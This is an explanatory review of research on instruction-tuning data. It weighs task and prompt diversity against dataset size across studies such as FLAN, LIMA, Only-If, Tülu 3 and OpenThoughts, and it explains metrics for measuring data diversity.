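The model has to recognise that 2x + 5 plays the part of *a* and 3y − 6 the part of *b*, and rewrite only that part of the expression:

((2x + 5 + 3y − 6) × (2x + 5 − (3y − 6)))³ + (log(5t) − cos 4k)

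Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-v0.3, a pretrained open model from the French company Mistral AI. They kept the training set at 50,000 items and varied the number of rules. The 2025 paper gives these accuracies on rules that were not in the training data:

| Rules in training | Average items per rule | Simpler patterns (depth 3) | More nested patterns (depth 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000 | 44% | 33% |
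| 20 | 2,500 | 49% | 52% |
| 40 | 1,250 | 80% | 58% |

Models trained on more rules with fewer examples of each did better in every case. There was no sharp threshold, since a model trained on only ten rules already got a third or more of the answers right. Nearly all of the gain on simpler patterns came between 20 and 40 rules, while most of the gain on nested patterns came between 10 and 20. Each curve has only three points, too few to tell where adding rules would stop helping.

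### Mixing specialist rules with others

A developer who wants a model for one kind of work may care more about harder cases of familiar rules than about unseen rules. To simulate this, Zhang and colleagues chose a set of specialist rules, trained the model on fairly simple expressions that used them, and tested it on more deeply nested ones. The rest of the training data used other algebra rules.

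The number of other rules affected accuracy much more than the number of specialist rules. With the mixture of the two kinds of data held fixed, raising the number of other rules from 5 to 40 increased accuracy from 7% to 33% with 20 specialist rules, and from 6% to 36% with 40. Doubling the specialist rules therefore changed accuracy by at most three percentage points.

The proportion of the data that each kind of rule received also mattered, and accuracy peaked in the middle:

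| Mixture ratio | With 20 other rules | With 40 other rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 49 | 16% | 19% |
| 5 : 45 | 27% | 40% |
| 10 : 40 | 22% | 26% |

The paper's chart and its caption disagree about which side of the ratio refers to which kind of rule, so the recommended amount of outside data is unclear. The caption puts the other rules first, which fits the accompanying text about adding more data from outside the specialism. On that reading, the best mixture had 10% of its items from other rules and 90% from specialist rules. If the chart's label is right, the best mixture had 90% from other rules. On either reading, more variety in the other rules helped at all three mixtures tested.

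### How much carries over to real instruction data

The string experiments change only the number of rules and keep the number of items fixed, so they are unusually clear evidence that variety can matter more than repetition. They are much weaker evidence about how many tasks a real dataset needs.

"iss becomes art" and "ana becomes ope" are hardly different tasks. Both ask the model to find some letters and replace them, and only the letters differ. A person would probably describe the whole dataset as a single task with many instructions. The experiment shows that a model needs many instructions to learn the general procedure instead of memorising each rule. It does not show that adding translation to a dataset of summaries would help with coding. The restricted families come closer to testing that kind of variety, but they too involve only replacing letters.

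The models also started with no knowledge, so some of the first several hundred rules probably taught them to read and apply the rule. A pretrained model has already been trained on a lot of text that states a rule and then follows it. The algebra results fit this, since ten rules were enough for partial success. Zhang and colleagues list the artificial data as a limitation because it may leave out factors such as language and knowledge from pretraining. They also say they have no theory to explain the results.

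The scoring may make the threshold look sharper than it is, because an answer counts as correct only if the whole string is right. A model that gets each letter right independently with 90% probability would get about 0.5% of 50-letter strings right. At 99% per letter it would get 61%, and at 99.9% it would get 95%. A steady improvement in per-letter accuracy could therefore appear as a sudden jump in whole-string accuracy. The models trained on few rules were still failing the task, but this possibility weakens the idea that something abrupt happens inside the model at 400 rules.

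### Later tests of the threshold

*ReSyn* (2026) is the closest later parallel, and it uses language models and reinforcement learning. It automatically generates reasoning puzzles, with a separate "environment" for each puzzle type that can produce any number of instances. The experiment varied the number of environments while keeping the total at about 16,000 items, and having many environments proved crucial to performance. Because the environments differ in structure and in the reasoning they require, they are better examples of separate tasks than rewriting rules.

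A smaller change to the prompts can help when it makes the correct output depend on their wording. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) studied supervised fine-tuning on Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes. When the training prompts always called the four moves Up, Down, Left and Right, the model kept using those names even when the instructions gave the moves different names. Replacing the names with four random words in each training example markedly improved results on unseen versions of the instructions. Ordinary rewording differs because it leaves the correct answer unchanged.

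Most of the other work on thresholds concerns in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. These experiments are further from instruction tuning, but they address a similar question. A model tends to memorise its training tasks when there are few of them, and to learn a method that also works on new tasks when there are many. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that this transition persists when the training tasks have more structure than in earlier studies, and that it does not depend on the distribution of test tasks.

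The number of training tasks a model needs depends heavily on the problem. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on parity problems, where the model must say whether a few secret positions in a string of zeros and ones contain an odd number of ones. With three secret positions and a string of length *d*, the number of training tasks needed grew in proportion to d log d. Going from 15 positions to 30 would therefore require about 2.5 times as many training tasks, although the number of possible tasks grows about ninefold, from 455 to 4,060, so the model does not need to see a fixed share of them. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) similarly finds that inputs with more dimensions require more varied tasks to perform comparably.

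*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) reports a result similar to the one for restricted rule families. It trained 480 small models, varying the number of tasks from 4 to 2,048 and, separately, how similar the tasks were. Models trained on many similar tasks did well on new tasks of the same sort but badly on others. Only models trained on many, widely varied tasks did well on both.

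Researchers disagree about whether enough diversity permanently prevents a model from memorizing. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) hypothesizes that above some critical level of diversity, a model generalizes and never falls back on memorizing. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found that models above the apparent threshold still moved closer to the memorizing solution as training went on. At 256 and 512 tasks, they approached it faster than they approached the general solution. The models still generalized after 100,000 training steps, so the disagreement is about what much longer training would do.

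Results near a threshold can also be unreliable. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) trained models on grammatical rules, using 50 random starting points for each mixture of data. Training was stable at low diversity, where models memorised, and at high diversity, where they settled on general rules, but it was unstable in between. If string rewriting behaves the same way, a single run with 400 rules could be misleading.

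The benefit of breadth may also depend on training time. *Facts in Stats* (2025), a study of artificial pretraining data, found that the most diverse data gave the best results only with enough training, and that an intermediate level of diversity was better when training time was limited. Zhang and colleagues made 50 passes over each string-rewriting dataset, so a developer who makes only two or three may not get the same advantage from spreading a fixed number of examples over as many instructions as possible.

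## Adding tasks and domains when tuning real language models

Inventing another letter-replacement rule is easy, but every real task needs a dataset, a written description and a way to score answers. The first researchers to test task breadth on real language therefore reused existing datasets, and they usually increased the number of tasks and examples together. Later researchers kept the number of examples fixed, and their results are more mixed.

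### The first task-scaling studies, 2021 and 2022

*Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (2021), an early experiment, tuned the pretrained model BART on tasks with instructions originally written for crowd workers. BART did better on unseen tasks when it was tuned on more tasks.

Wei and colleagues ran a similar experiment in the same year with FLAN, a model with 137 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They kept three clusters of tasks out of training: judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering factual questions without a reference text, and commonsense reasoning. They then trained on one to seven other clusters, starting with those that contained the most datasets. Average performance on the three unseen clusters rose as they added more, and was still rising at seven. Only sentiment analysis, which asks whether a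 text is positive or negative, added almost nothing.

Each new cluster brought new examples as well as new kinds of task, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Wei and colleagues trained all their models for 30,000 steps, so the broader mixtures did not get more training. They always added the clusters in the same order, so the experiment also cannot show which cluster helped which test.

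The benefit also depended on model size. When Wei and colleagues repeated the tuning on models with 422 million to 137 billion parameters, it helped the two largest but made the models with 8 billion or fewer worse at unseen tasks. They suggested that learning roughly 40 tasks might use up a small model's capacity. Size alone cannot explain the decline, since later models with about 7 billion parameters gain a great deal from instruction tuning.

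T0, another model from this period, shows that training on many tasks does not guarantee good results on unfamiliar ones. When Wang and colleagues tested it on the unseen tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions, it did only slightly better than T5, a pretrained model with no instruction tuning. They suspected that T0's training prompts were too different in style from their own instructions. Similarly, when Ouyang and colleagues tested models on requests from OpenAI's customers, hired judges preferred a model tuned on similar requests to one tuned on T0's data. Wang and colleagues' own model, Tk-Instruct, did better in every category than the other models that had not trained on the test tasks, but it still trailed models trained directly on those tasks by a sizable margin.

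Collections then grew quickly. In 2022, Google tuned Flan-PaLM on 9, 89, 282 and then 1,836 tasks, and most of the improvement on unseen benchmarks came by 282. The last 1,554 tasks all came from Super-NaturalInstructions, so the smaller gains after that point could mean that a few hundred tasks are enough, or that these tasks resembled one another or the earlier ones. Meta gathered about 2,000 tasks for OPT-IML the same year and tested the model separately on task categories absent from training, new tasks in familiar categories and new examples of familiar tasks.

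Researchers also disagreed about what models were learning from these tasks. When Wei and colleagues removed the instructions from FLAN's training data, leaving only inputs and outputs, the model became substantially worse at unseen tasks, which suggests that the instructions mattered. But *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023) removed either the task description or the worked example from prompts that normally contained both, and performance fell less than expected in each case. Part of the improvement on unseen tasks may therefore come from learning the answer format.

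### Varied and uniform prompts at equal size

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued for small, varied datasets in *LIMA*. They tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 examples, chosen for the quality of the responses and the variety of the prompts. Human evaluators tended to prefer its responses to those of a model of the same size tuned on the 52,000 machine-generated examples of the Alpaca dataset. Because the two datasets differ in quality, variety and size, they also ran smaller experiments that tried to separate the effects of these factors.

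"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested variety by tuning one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 examples from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and another on 2,000 examples from wikiHow, a site of how-to articles. Each model wrote five responses to every test prompt, and ChatGPT graded their helpfulness from 1 to 6. The Stack Exchange model scored significantly higher.

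Zhou and colleagues describe the Stack Exchange prompts as heterogeneous and the wikiHow prompts as homogeneous, but they acknowledge that the two sources may differ in other ways. They drew the wikiHow articles from 19 categories, so the topics varied widely, but the form hardly varied because every prompt was the title of a how-to article. The experiment is therefore closer to a test of varied forms of request than of varied topics.

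The responses also differed in length. In the 1,000-example LIMA dataset, wikiHow responses averaged 1,811 tokens (words or pieces of words) and Stack Exchange responses about 525. Language models used as graders tend to favor long answers, so a length bias in ChatGPT probably does not explain why the Stack Exchange model did better. But a model trained only on long articles may answer a simple question with a long article and lose marks for style rather than for the narrowness of its training prompts.

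Response quality also affected scores. A model trained on 2,000 unfiltered Stack Exchange examples scored half a point lower than the one trained on filtered examples. Zhou and colleagues also found that adding examples without diversifying the prompts brought rapidly diminishing returns.

### Coding models with a little general data

Zhang and colleagues' experiments with artificial rules suggested that the number of instructions matters more than the number of examples. In *Only-If*, they also tested this idea on real data. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a model pretrained on code, on coding problems from the OSS-Instruct dataset, then replaced some of these problems with general instructions from Alpaca. They evaluated the results on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems, and on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which check the same problems with more test cases.

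| Training data | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 coding items | 62.2 | 56.7 | 75.7 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
| 18,000 coding, 2,000 general | 68.3 | 61.6 | 75.4 | 63.2 | 67.1 |
| 15,000 coding, 5,000 general | 64.6 | 57.9 | 73.9 | 61.4 | 64.5 |
| 75,000 coding items | 66.5 | 61.6 | 75.4 | 61.9 | 66.4 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the mixture with 2,000 general items beat a coding dataset nearly four times its size. The 0.7-point lead comes from very few problems. The two models have identical scores on HumanEval+ and MBPP. The 1.8-point gap on HumanEval amounts to three of its 164 problems, and the gap on MBPP+ is five of 378.

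A difference of three problems could easily be due to chance. If two equally good models disagree on only 20 of the 164 problems, a lead of four for either one would be unremarkable. The four tests also aren't four independent pieces of evidence, because each plus version reuses the original's problems. Zhang and colleagues report a single score for each mixture, with no error bars. The results suggest that 20,000 mixed items did about as well as 75,000 coding items, which is still a large reduction in data.

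The comparison at equal size is stronger. Replacing 2,000 of the 20,000 coding items with general ones raised the average by 2.9 points, including a gain of ten problems on HumanEval and eight on HumanEval+. The average rose and then fell as the number of general items increased from 1,000 to 5,000 (66.2, 67.1, 66.2, 66.0 and 64.5), so the benefit peaked at 10% of the data and had almost vanished at 25%. In CodeQwen-7B, another coding model, replacing 2,000 items raised the average from 65.4 to 68.1, while replacing 4,000 raised it only to 66.0. Luck is a less likely explanation because both models improved and peaked at roughly the same share of general items.

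At 75,000 items, seven of the eight mixtures beat the coding-only dataset, and the average gain across all eight was about one point. All eight comparisons share one baseline, so if the coding-only run scored low by chance, every mixture would look better than it should.

Alpaca's general instructions are less like the test problems than the coding items they replaced, so the gain cannot come from making the training data more like the test. This makes the small experiment better evidence for breadth than some larger ones. Zhang and colleagues think the general items help a model understand the English in a coding request. That explanation is plausible for a model pretrained mainly on code, but if it is right, developers have less reason to expect the same gain in a model that already understands ordinary requests well.

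### A general assistant trained mostly on maths and code

For general-purpose models, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-v0.3 on different amounts of UltraInteract, a dataset of multi-step problems in maths, coding and logic. They used it alone or mixed with Alpaca or OpenOrca, a collection based on FLAN's language-processing tasks with responses written by OpenAI models. They then averaged scores on tests of coding, maths, general knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. The instruction-following test was IFEval, which uses constraints that a program can check.

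| Training data | Average | IFEval | Average without IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 UltraInteract | 39.1 | 25.3 | 47.3 |
| 10,000 UltraInteract, 10,000 OpenOrca | 44.9 | 43.9 | 49.0 |
| 10,000 UltraInteract, 10,000 Alpaca | 44.8 | 36.4 | 51.5 |
| 80,000 UltraInteract | 41.7 | 24.7 | 51.6 |
| 60,000 UltraInteract, 20,000 OpenOrca | 45.9 | 42.3 | 51.2 |
| 60,000 UltraInteract, 20,000 Alpaca | 43.3 | 33.0 | 50.8 |

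Broadening the data raised the overall average more than enlarging it did. Replacing half of the 20,000 items with OpenOrca gained 5.9 points, while quadrupling the UltraInteract data gained 2.6.

Much of this advantage comes from IFEval. Without it, the gain from OpenOrca at 20,000 items falls from 5.9 points to 1.8, and the gain from Alpaca falls from 5.7 to 4.2. The 20,000-item OpenOrca mixture also no longer beats 80,000 UltraInteract items, scoring 49.0 against 51.6, while the Alpaca mixture almost matches them at 51.5. At 80,000 items in total, the mixtures score between 50.5 and 51.9 without IFEval, so they do little or no better on the other tests than UltraInteract alone.

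The table does not show exactly how much IFEval counts toward the overall average. No fixed weighting of the last two columns reproduces the first, and Zhang and colleagues do not explain why. The gains on IFEval are large enough that the direction of the effect is still clear.

IFEval has 541 prompts, so a score near 40% has a standard error of about two points. Gains of 11 and 19 points are much larger than that, but the differences of a point or two in the other columns are harder to interpret. With UltraInteract alone, the average was 39.1, 41.0, 40.4 and 41.7 at 20,000, 40,000, 60,000 and 80,000 items. The dip at 60,000 suggests that ordinary variation between runs is at least a fraction of a point. Three training runs of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on the same data, differing only in the random seed (which determines the order of the data and other chance events), had averages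 ranging from 70.0 to 72.6. Five runs of the 8-billion-parameter model ranged from 59.8 to 60.1.

Adding more UltraInteract data did not improve the IFEval score, which was 25.3 with 20,000 items and 24.7 with 80,000. This is the clearest case in these experiments of quantity failing to replace breadth. However, OpenOrca and Alpaca may have helped either because they were broader or because they were closer to the test. UltraInteract contains maths, code and logic problems, while IFEval tests instructions such as writing a text of a certain length. Ordinary requests are both more varied than UltraInteract and more like IFEval. To separate these explanations, Zhang and colleagues would have had to add an equal number of items from a domain unlike any of the tests.

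### More data from the same mixture

Tülu 3 tested the effect of dataset size alone by training models on stratified subsamples of its instruction data, with each source's share held constant. The full dataset contained 939,344 prompts from many sources, including real conversations, maths problems, code, scientific texts and requests in many languages.

Average performance kept improving up to the full mixture. The gains were large on some tests, such as GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. But the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, fell as the data grew.

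This is direct evidence for size, because the range of sources was the same at every point, but it does not show that breadth is unimportant. A larger subsample also contains more unique prompts from each source, so it covers more of that source's topics. Extra examples may also help a dataset that already mixes many kinds of request more than they help a narrow one, as the general-assistant experiments suggest. UltraInteract alone brought small gains, and none on IFEval, at sizes where the Tülu 3 mixture was still improving.

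The Tülu 3 developers also removed one source or group of sources at a time from the data for their 8-billion-parameter model. AlpacaEval, which compares responses to general requests, and IFEval responded to different kinds of data:

| Data removed | Average of all tests | AlpacaEval | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | 12.4 | 72.8 | 76.2 |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 58.9 | 7.5 | 70.1 | 75.8 |
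| Persona data (synthetic maths, code and constraints) | 58.6 | 13.5 | 53.6 | 76.8 |
| Maths data | 58.2 | 12.0 | 70.6 | 64.1 |

Each removal mostly hurt the test that most resembled the missing data. Without the real conversations, the AlpacaEval score fell by two-fifths, while the GSM8K score hardly moved. The persona data included 29,980 items based on the kinds of constraint IFEval tests, and removing all the persona data lowered the IFEval score by 19 points. Removing a source also made the dataset smaller, but a smaller size alone would not produce such a selective pattern. These results support adding data for each skill that matters to users more than they support the idea that any new domain improves performance everywhere.

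### General behavior from narrow data

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* that a pretrained model can begin to follow general instructions after training on a single task. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B separately on each of five datasets: requests for short Python programs, school maths problems, poems, recipes and chess games. The input for each poem was just a request to write a poem with a given title. The Python dataset was the smallest, with 374 examples, and the largest had 1,000 each.

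They then compared each model's responses to AlpacaEval's general instructions with those of the same base model tuned on LIMA's 1,030 varied examples. Two equally good models would each win 50% of the time. The percentages below are length-corrected win rates averaged over five training runs.

| Fine-tuning data | Wins, Llama-2-7B | Wins, OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
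| Maths problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Training on maths problems raised Llama-2-7B's win rate about tenfold. When asked how US states got their names, the models trained on maths, poems, recipes or code answered the question. They kept small traces of their training. For example, the maths model often ended unrelated responses with the marker that precedes the final answer in its dataset, but it imitated the dataset's full style only when an instruction closely resembled a maths problem. The chess model responded to almost everything with a chess game, perhaps because nearly all chess games start with one of a few moves.

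Two further experiments suggest why so little data is enough. In the first, Hewitt and colleagues trained models on LIMA's responses with the instructions deleted, and these models won about 43% of comparisons with the normally tuned ones. In the second, they did no training and instead wrote three rules that changed the probabilities of Llama-2-7B's next word. One rule made ending the response gradually more likely, one penalised repetition, and one adjusted the probabilities of 15 words or symbols. With these rules, the model won 24.4% of comparisons, about the same as the best single-task result for Llama-2-7B. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that pretrained models have already learned which responses suit which instructions, and that quite simple changes are enough to make them follow instructions.

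Llama-2-7B gave an instruction's real response a higher probability than a response to a different instruction in 80.4% of cases before instruction tuning and in 77.4% after. Results were similar for OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately included instruction data in its pretraining text, so it is less likely that the models had simply seen instruction tuning before.

These results are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the argument for breadth, that a model needs many kinds of task before it can follow unfamiliar instructions at all. The experiments with artificial instructions found a threshold of several hundred rules, but those models started from random weights. A pretrained model does not face this threshold, at least for everyday requests.

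Varied data also had a clear advantage in the same experiments. The maths dataset had 1,000 examples and LIMA had 1,030, but the model tuned on LIMA won about three times as many comparisons. Breadth is probably not the only cause, since LIMA's responses are also more like the long explanations that suit general requests. The 43% result for responses alone suggests that much of the advantage comes from training on good responses to many kinds of request, even without the requests themselves.

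AlpacaEval is also a less demanding test than IFEval for this purpose. A narrowly trained model can answer a general question coherently and still ignore an instruction to use a certain number of words. Mistral-7B trained on UltraInteract alone scored only about 25% on IFEval, and more of the same data did not help.

LIMA offers some evidence that pretrained models can go well beyond their tuning data. Zhou and colleagues found that 88% of the 50 LIMA responses they examined met the prompt's requirements. On 20 prompts with no training example of a related format, 80% of responses met them. With only 20 such prompts, the difference is too small to show whether missing coverage did any harm.

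### Mixing sources of reasoning problems

The most direct result against adding variety comes from reasoning data. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) aimed to build the best open dataset for training models to solve hard maths, code and science problems by writing out long chains of reasoning. They first compared many sources of questions, including 27 for code, by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 questions from each source. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, wrote the responses.

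They then tested mixtures. They took the best one, two, four, eight or sixteen sources, drew an equal number of questions from each, and kept the total at 31,600. These are the results for mixtures of code sources, with standard errors between 0.3 and 1.2 points:

| Code sources mixed | Average on all tests | Code tests | Maths tests | Science tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.9 | 23.1 | 54.5 | 43.1 |
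| 2 | 41.3 | 27.3 | 54.7 | 42.1 |
| 4 | 38.6 | 24.2 | 52.2 | 39.8 |
| 8 | 37.0 | 21.8 | 51.9 | 37.7 |
| 16 | 36.4 | 20.8 | 50.1 | 39.1 |

Tuning on two sources of coding questions gave a score 4.9 points higher than tuning on sixteen, a gap far larger than the standard errors. Maths and science scores also fell when the coding questions came from more sources. Guha and colleagues found that using no more than two sources was best for maths and science questions as well, and concluded that the quality of the sources mattered more than the variety gained by mixing them.

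The design cannot show that variety itself did harm, because sources were added in order of rank, each worse than the ones before it by the study's own measure. The best code source gave an average score of 38.8 when used alone, and the worst gave 21.6. A mixture of sixteen sources therefore had lower quality as well as greater variety. Testing variety on its own would require mixing sources of equal quality.

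The top of the ranking comes close to such a test. The two best code sources scored 38.8 and 38.4 alone, and their mixture scored 41.3. This looks like a benefit from variety among equally good sources, but some of it may be noise, because a single-source run in the mixing experiment scored 39.9 with what appears to be the same source that earlier scored 38.8. A third source was nearly as good as the best two, scoring 37.7 alone, yet the four-source mixture scored only 38.6. If mixing equally good sources helps, the benefit seems to run out quickly.

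The starting model also matters. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been instruction-tuned, so it did not need new data to learn to handle general requests. The tests also covered only maths, code and science problems. These conditions favour a narrow dataset, whereas a developer who tunes a pretrained model into a general assistant faces the opposite conditions.

Performance still rose strongly with dataset size when Guha and colleagues trained on 316 to 31,600 examples, and they went on to build a dataset of 1.2 million. That dataset covered three domains, with 850,000 maths, 250,000 code and 100,000 science examples. Their experiments on mixing sources varied only the sources within each domain, so they do not show whether a dataset of maths alone would have worked as well.

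### Work in 2026

Recent work often treats the early results on task breadth as settled. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) credits the FLAN, T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions studies with establishing that instruction diversity is important. It investigates the narrower question of whether ordinary tuning on a single task changes how well a model handles unseen rewordings of the task's instruction, and whether this depends on the wording used in training.

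*FineInstructions* (2026) describes a collection of more than a billion synthetic instructions, of which 36.6% concern science, 10.4% medicine, 0.58% maths and 0.25% code. Even the small maths share amounts to about six million instructions. The paper suggests using the collection for experiments that change the mixture of topics and task types, or that raise the proportion of one specialism. With a billion instructions, researchers could vary breadth and size independently over a much wider range than the 20,000 to 80,000 items that Zhang and colleagues used.

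They could also test larger models. The experiments in *LIMA*, *Only-If*, *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* and *OpenThoughts* that compared varied and uniform data at a fixed or nearly fixed size all used models with about 7 billion parameters. FLAN's results reversed between 8 billion and 68 billion parameters, so the best balance between breadth and dataset size for a small model may not be best for a large one.

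## How diversity is measured

To vary breadth and size separately, researchers need to measure breadth. Counts of tasks and unique prompts measure it poorly, so most researchers compute a score from the texts themselves. Many such scores exist, and Havrilla and colleagues consider it practically impossible to pick a definitive one because different scores track model performance in different settings.

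*Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (Yang, Nan and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 existing measures and proposes a twelfth. The formulas below follow that paper's versions unless another source is cited.

### Vocabulary

The oldest measures are based on word counts. The type-token ratio is the number of distinct tokens in a text divided by the total number, so "the cat saw the dog" scores 4/5. Long texts repeat more words and score lower, so Yang and colleagues computed the ratio on 30 random tokens from each item and averaged the results over the dataset.

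A refinement called vocd-D computes the ratio for samples of *k* tokens, with *k* from 10 to 50, and fits this curve:

ratio = (D / k) · ( √(1 + 2k/D) − 1 )

*D* is the only unknown. A larger *D* means that the ratio falls more slowly as the sample grows, which indicates a richer vocabulary.

Both measures describe variety within each item but do not compare items with each other, so a dataset made of one well-written paragraph copied thousands of times could still score highly.

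### Distances between embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, chosen so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. Researchers usually compare two embeddings by cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. The distance is 0 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 1 for embeddings at right angles.

The simplest measure is the sum or average of the distances between all pairs of items. Widely separated items dominate the total, so a dataset with few distinct prompts can score higher than one with many. For example, if a dataset has 50 copies of a translation request and 50 copies of a request to fix a bug, and the two requests are at distance 1, the average distance over all pairs is about 0.51. A hundred different prompts, each at distance 0.5 from all the others, average 0.5.

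The nearest-neighbor distance avoids this problem by averaging only each item's distance to its closest neighbor. It gives 0 for the copied requests and 0.5 for the hundred different prompts. But it also gives 0 to any dataset in which every item appears twice, however varied the items are.

Two other measures describe spread. Cluster inertia divides the items into groups and adds up the squared distance from each item to the center of its group. Radius is the geometric mean of the standard deviations of the embeddings along each dimension.

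### Coverage of a larger pool

Developers usually choose a dataset from a larger pool, so some measures ask how well the chosen items represent the pool. Facility location takes its name from the problem of placing warehouses near customers. For every item *x* in the pool, it finds the closest chosen item *s* and adds up the distances:

facility location = sum over all x in the pool of [ smallest d(x, s) among the chosen items s ]

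In this form, a smaller value means better coverage. Yang and colleagues evidently summed similarities instead of distances, because their published scores increase with coverage, from 125,000 for a dataset that repeats one item to 299,000 for 10,000 random items.

Unusual prompts add little to a facility location score because a rare kind of request may be close to only a few others in the pool, while a prompt in a crowded region is close to thousands. The score also measures coverage of the pool, which matches coverage of users' requests only if the pool resembles what users ask.

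Cluster entropy, which Yang and colleagues call partition entropy, sorts the pool into groups of similar items and measures how evenly the chosen items are spread over the groups. If *p* is the share of chosen items in each group, then:

entropy = − sum over groups of p · ln(p)

Suppose a developer has 100 prompts in four clusters. With 25 prompts in each, every cluster's share *p* is 0.25, and the entropy is −4 × 0.25 × ln(0.25) = 1.39. If 97 prompts fall in one cluster and one falls in each of the other three, the large cluster contributes 0.030 and each small one 0.046, for a total of about 0.17.

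Raising *e* to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of clusters. The even split has e^1.39 ≈ 4 effective clusters, and the uneven one has e^0.17 ≈ 1.2. Both datasets have 100 prompts spread over four clusters, so neither count would distinguish them.

The calculation leaves out how different the clusters are from each other. Four clusters of equal size could be translation, poetry, tax advice and debugging, or translation into French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. The calculation also treats an even split as ideal, although a developer whose users mostly ask for one kind of help may reasonably want an uneven one.

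### Vendi score and log-determinant

The Vendi score takes similarity between items into account. It starts with a table of the similarity between every pair of items, with 1 for identical items, and divides the table by the number of items *n*. The eigenvalues of the table, written λ, show how much of the variation lies along each of a set of independent directions. They add up to 1, so they can play the role that the shares *p* play in cluster entropy:

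Vendi score = exp( − sum of λ · ln(λ) )

In the example with four clusters of 25 prompts, suppose the prompts within each cluster are identical. If prompts from different clusters have a similarity of 0, the four nonzero eigenvalues are all 0.25 and the score is 4, the same as the effective number of clusters. If the similarity between clusters is 0.5, the score falls to 2.9, and at 0.9 it falls to 1.4. The four Romance languages would therefore score lower than four unrelated tasks.

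*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2023) extends the score to a family whose order, *q*, sets how much weight rare items get, with lower orders giving them more. The score of order *q* is (sum of λ^q)^(1/(1 − q)), and the ordinary Vendi score is the limit as *q* approaches 1. For the 97/1/1/1 split, with unrelated clusters, the score is 1.65 at order 0.5, 1.18 at order 1 and 1.03 as the order goes to infinity. Yang and colleagues used 0.5 because they expected severe imbalance in some of their datasets. Someone who cares about rare requests should prefer a low order, but how much they matter is a judgement that can't be settled from the data.

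The log-determinant is the logarithm of the determinant of the same similarity table, before the division by *n*. For two items with similarity *s*, the determinant is 1 − s², so it is 0.75 when *s* is 0.5 and 0.19 when *s* is 0.9. If a dataset contains even one exact duplicate, the determinant is 0 and its logarithm is minus infinity.

The table's determinant is also exactly 0 when a dataset has more items than its embeddings have dimensions. Yang and colleagues used 4,096-dimensional embeddings, so the finite values they report for datasets of 10,000 items must come from rounding error or a small correction to the table.

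### Datasets made of copies

Yang and colleagues built some datasets by copying a few items until they had 10,000. This is an easy test for a diversity measure because the correct ranking of the datasets by diversity is obvious. The table shows scores computed with embeddings from Meta's LLaMA-3-8B. NovelSum is Yang and colleagues' own measure.

| Dataset of 10,000 items | Type-token ratio | Average cosine distance | Nearest-neighbor distance | Cluster entropy (bits) | NovelSum |
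|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 item, 10,000 copies | 0.887 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 100 items, 100 copies each | 0.866 | 0.634 | 0.001 | 6.50 | 0.461 |
| 5,000 items, 2 copies each | 0.871 | 0.634 | 0.001 | 9.72 | 0.656 |
| 10,000 different random items | 0.870 | 0.634 | 0.606 | 9.80 | 0.675 |

The type-token ratio is highest for the dataset that repeats a single item. Average distance is the same for 100 distinct items as for 10,000, because only about 1% of the pairs in the 100-item dataset are copies of each other. Nearest-neighbor distance is too sensitive to copies, and is no higher for 5,000 distinct items than for 100.

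Cluster entropy ranks all four datasets correctly, but the last two score close together. The entropies are in bits, so the effective number of clusters is 2 to the power of the entropy, or about 840 for the 5,000 items and 890 for the 10,000, out of 1,000 clusters. Once a dataset has reached nearly every cluster, adding more items inside them hardly changes the score.

### Counts of tags

Embeddings place texts by overall meaning, which may hide what the user wants done. In *#InsTag*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT tag each query with its intentions, without giving it a fixed list of tags. One query could get several tags, such as a coding task, an output format and error handling.

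ChatGPT produced more than 100,000 different tags for a collection of open datasets. Lu and colleagues cleaned these by first dropping tags that appeared fewer than 20 times, which left 8,541. They then merged variant spellings and near-synonyms, such as "information request" and "request for more information", which left 6,587. Finally, they merged tags that almost always appeared together.

One tag-based approach measures a dataset's diversity as the share of the whole tag set that appears in it, and its complexity as the average number of tags per query. GPT-4 judged the tags fully correct for 96.1% of the queries it checked. Three people also checked a sample of 40 cases. By majority vote they found no errors, but they agreed only moderately on whether the tags fitted the queries, with a score of 0.47 for agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect.

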